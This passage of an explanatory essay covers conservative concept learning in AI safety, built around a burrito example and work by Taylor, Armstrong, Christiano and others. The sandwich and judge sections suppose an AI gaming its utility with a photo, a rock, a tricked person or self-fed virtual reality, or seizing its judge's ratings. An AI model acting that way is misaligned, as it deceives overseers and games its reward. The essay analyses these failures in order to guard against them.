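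The same issue arises in research on language generation, where an algorithm sees more and more strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that this is possible for every list of candidate languages, whereas identifying the language usually isn't. This suggests that a system might make a valid sixth burrito without knowing exactly where the concept ends. However, the guarantee holds only after some finite number of examples, which could be far more than five.

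An algorithm can also succeed while covering almost none of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that produces only powers of 10, which are always valid if the language contains every positive whole number. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that always covers at least an eighth of the language in the long run, so staying valid doesn't require such narrow output. But that fraction depends on the order of the strings, which *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) calls arbitrary.

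### The narrowest rule of all

A learner can avoid comparing overlapping rules by accepting only what they all accept. "All odd primes" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" share the primes from 3 to 19. Adding the multiples-of-8 rule leaves 3, 5, 11, 13 and 19. But for every number that isn't an example, some rule fits the answers and excludes it, so a learner that applied every rule that fits the answers would accept only the examples.

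Only a demand for simplicity prevents this, and simplicity depends on the language used to state the rule. The five remaining numbers are the ones up to 19 that end in 3 or 5 when written in base eight. Someone who counts in base eight might find that rule simpler than one about primes, and it is also narrower. If a programmer has already stored the four examples under a one-letter name, the bare list is the shortest rule, because it can be written as that one letter.

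The bare list's coverage also depends on the description. For Taylor and colleagues' screwdriver system, the bare list permits nothing new only because the scans are so precise that no new screwdriver's scan exactly matches one on the list. With coarser scans, the same list would permit many new screwdrivers.

### Which burritos each description admits

If a system records only a burrito's weight, temperature and photograph, a good burrito and a copy containing botulinum toxin can have identical records. Any rule based on those records must then treat the two alike, as with model metamers. Even a rule that accepts only the five listed records would accept a poisoned copy whose record matches one of them.

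Recording the exact position of every molecule causes the opposite problem, because a harmless sixth burrito differs from the first five almost everywhere. Allowing some distance from the examples doesn't solve it. Suppose distance is the mass of material that must change to turn one burrito into another. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs well under a milligram, while a bean weighs hundreds of milligrams, so any boundary loose enough to admit a copy of an example with one extra bean would also admit a poisoned copy.

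A better description might list the substances in each burrito, so that the system can reject any burrito containing a substance that the examples lack. This rule excludes botulinum toxin and ricin without anyone naming them, which is the aim of conservatism as Arbital describes it. It could still miss radioactive iodine, because iodized salt contains ordinary iodine and many chemical tests can't tell the two apart. It would also reject a harmless new spice. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* acknowledges that any new way of making burritos will produce unusual ones, so a system that avoids unusual burritos could end up unable to act.

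Recording an irrelevant feature can be dangerous too. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagines that cosmic rays have raised the level of carbon-14 in all the example burritos. The level is back to normal when the system makes its own, so no ordinary burrito fits the learned concept. But some examples contained flecks of tin foil, so the concept allows a little metal. The system could then fill a burrito with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon until the proportion of carbon-14 is high enough. Jessica Taylor, who made the proposal, objected that such burritos would themselves be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but replied that the concept makes them only improbable, while it rules out normal burritos completely. He admits the example is contrived, but it shows that a narrow boundary can favour engineered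 cases when the examples share an accidental property.

### Boundaries around causes

Arbital proposes drawing the concept's boundary around the causes of sensory data, so that it applies to burritos in the world instead of images of burritos. This assumes that the system's model of the world represents a poisoned burrito differently from a safe one, even when both look the same.

Taylor and colleagues show how hard this can be with a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. The system summarizes each state of the world *S* as a short list of numbers φ(*S*), and compares it with a state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich:

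$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2$$

The system could cheat by putting a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and by tricking a person into reporting food. Taylor and colleagues suggest catching this by choosing a φ that helps predict future observations, since moving the camera would expose the picture. But a system that fed itself a convincing virtual reality could make all its future observations match those from a real sandwich.

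They suggest, as an idea to explore, requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual reality, it can still look around and find no sandwich, so φ is far from its value for a real one. If φ can't jump, it must still be far from that value just after the system enters. But a limit on each step might not stop φ from reaching that value through many small steps.

For the burrito, the useful prediction is what happens to a person who eats it. A model that has learned some medicine could predict this, but one that has only watched people assemble burritos probably couldn't. Even a system that uses the right causes can produce a bad result. Arbital's conservative system for producing smiles might require that real people feel real pleasure, and then give them heroin because it is an existing drug.

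### Who or what makes the choice

Several people and processes influence the representation, usually at different times.

| Who or what chooses | How | What could go wrong with the burrito |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | They pick features, distances and backgrounds | They overlook a poison |
| Makers of sensors and datasets | They determine what the data contain | A camera records no chemistry |
| The pretraining objective | It favours features that help with the training task | Rare contaminants barely affect the task |
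| Users | They supply examples and answer questions | They can't see or taste the toxin |
| The AI's own concepts | They supply the variables in its model of the world | People may misunderstand what a variable represents |

Sensors limit all later choices, and people who make datasets often choose without noticing. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable about a network that seemed to distinguish American from Soviet tanks but had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. They also report that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory once trained a classifier to identify insects on microscope slides. The classifier relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides, because the laboratory had prepared different insects on different days.

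Christiano (2016) would let a judge decide. He considers it hopeless to expect an AI to generalize "burrito" as intended, and would instead define a burrito as whatever an actual evaluation process would accept given enough time. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can then earn a high reward by making definite burritos, so designers needn't build in conservatism. If the judge checked only 1% of burritos, it could use 50 times the producer's resources on each and increase the total resources used by about half.

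Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the Arbital proposal, replied that generalizing cautiously from examples seems much simpler than defining an ideal judge. He also asked whether the AI could seize control of the judge's ratings or use a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano's proposal has the advantage that people can improve the judge, for instance by giving it a chemistry laboratory. But the judge's tests then become the representation, and the judge would still miss a poison that passes them all.

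### Keeping several candidate concepts

Armstrong's later approach, concept extrapolation, postpones part of the choice. He describes it in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In one test, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". When the system later finds smiling faces marked "sad", it should generate two candidate concepts, one based on expressions and one on words.

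Armstrong accepts that counting only two features is a human judgment. When pictures show the same digit twice, one above the other, people see two features, but each curve of each digit could also separate the zeros from the ones. Unlabelled data can indicate which features matter. For example, if later pictures show a zero above a one, the system should treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

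The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised an objection that resembles grue. The record of Bitcoin transactions keeps growing, so one could define a value that reverses when the record reaches a new length. Armstrong replied that people's values rarely behave like this, and that most odd extrapolations would cancel out if many were combined. Filan pointed out that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, which would leave the system indifferent to everything. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity and to what people say they want from their own values. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on human judgment and on a language in which to measure simplicity.

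Armstrong thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it from the list. In the burrito example, a system whose list doesn't include "free of toxins" as part of the concept can't select it, however cautiously it combines the other candidates.

### Whether an AI's concepts will resemble ours

If an AI's concepts resembled human ones, people could leave more of the choice to the AI. *Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015) explored this possibility before large language models existed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training on vast amounts of human writing plausibly gives current AIs many human-like representations, including of honesty and harmlessness. Researchers who look inside these systems often find features they can understand, though he warns that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects.

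Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods produce a tangle of alien drives. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim describes a potentially huge space of things that only machines know. Kim's example is a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that human players still can't fully generalize.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs' motivations will be somewhat alien, but doubts that this makes disaster inevitable. An image classifier can make errors that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. He adds that alien motivations make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and that relying on such motivations in smarter-than-human systems would be extremely dangerous.

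The answer probably differs between concepts. An AI that understands chemistry is likely to have a concept close to "botulinum toxin", because the molecule is the same whoever studies it. "Safe to eat" depends on who is eating, since chocolate is food for people but can poison dogs. An AI can learn this concept from human writing too, but knowing a concept doesn't ensure that the AI will use it to draw the boundary.

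### Searching inside the boundary

Blind spots matter most when a system searches for the best case that its rule accepts. Suppose one in a thousand accepted burritos is poisonous because of a difference that the features don't record. A burrito picked at random is then poisonous 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the system considers *N* random burritos and makes the cheapest, and that the poisonous ones are always cheapest because they skip a safety step. The probability of making a poisonous burrito is

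$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

The probability that the search selects a poisonous candidate is 63% for 1,000 candidates and over 99.99% for 10,000. If poison had no connection with price, the probability would stay at 0.1% however many candidates were searched. A search therefore tends to select unrecorded differences that help with whatever it is optimizing.

More examples may not be enough. *Communicating concepts in value learning* describes a superhuman engineer given millions of examples of acceptable and unacceptable burritos, and argues that disaster would still be likely because the examples can't cover most possible actions. Taylor and colleagues add that many models trained on correctly labelled strange cases remain vulnerable to other strange cases.

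The choice of what to optimize can also create new extremes. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* suggested making burritos that take little information to describe, given good recipes. The reply was that such burritos would be small, cold and crystalline.

Another option is to search less hard. Taylor and colleagues discuss "quantilizers", which choose at random from, say, the top 1% of actions. Choosing this way multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 100, so the burrito above would be poisonous at most 10% of the time. But "the top 1%" requires a measure over actions, and it is hard to find one under which random actions are safe and the top 1% are still useful.

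Arbital suggests a definition of conservatism that automatically treats a case as exceptional if it is the only accepted case with some special property that the search is looking for. However, every planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

### Asking when representations disagree

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. One way to find them is "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a system keeps every plausible hypothesis, classifies a case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. In the tank parable, a system that considered both tank type and brightness would ask about an American tank on a sunny day. The imitator that asks for help, described earlier, applies a similar idea to actions.

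The same approach can combine representations. A system might accept a burrito only if rules based on its photograph, its ingredients and a chemical test all accept it. The set of burritos it accepts lies inside the set each rule accepts, so it is at least as narrow under any measure. But someone still has to choose which representations to include. Using photographs from three cameras would not help with a poisoned burrito, because the poison doesn't show in any of them. Including every possible representation would again mean rejecting everything new.

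Each representation also adds false alarms. If five rules each independently reject 5% of harmless cases, they disagree on about 23% of those cases. With 20 rules, the figure is 64%. People may then approve requests without much thought, or lack the knowledge to answer, so the system should also report which rule raised the concern.

A learner may also need too many questions. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, 20 questions are enough to choose among a million. But suppose the true rule is "primes from 3 to 19" and each rival adds one different number to it. A question about any number then eliminates at most one rival, so a million rivals could take a million questions. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* warns that this could happen when the hypotheses are computer programs. The guarantees for "Knows What It Knows" learning also require that one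 of the hypotheses considered is correct, and efficient methods exist only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

Researchers could test the approach in simulation by first fixing several representations and the rules based on them, then asking a separate team to choose the hazards. A search program would look for the cheapest accepted design with increasing effort, while the researchers recorded how often that design was hazardous and how many harmless new designs the system flagged. A hazard rate that rose with search effort would reveal a shared blind spot. The researchers should also compare the system with a single detector that combines all the same measurements into one distance, which could hide a small amount of toxin among many harmless differences.
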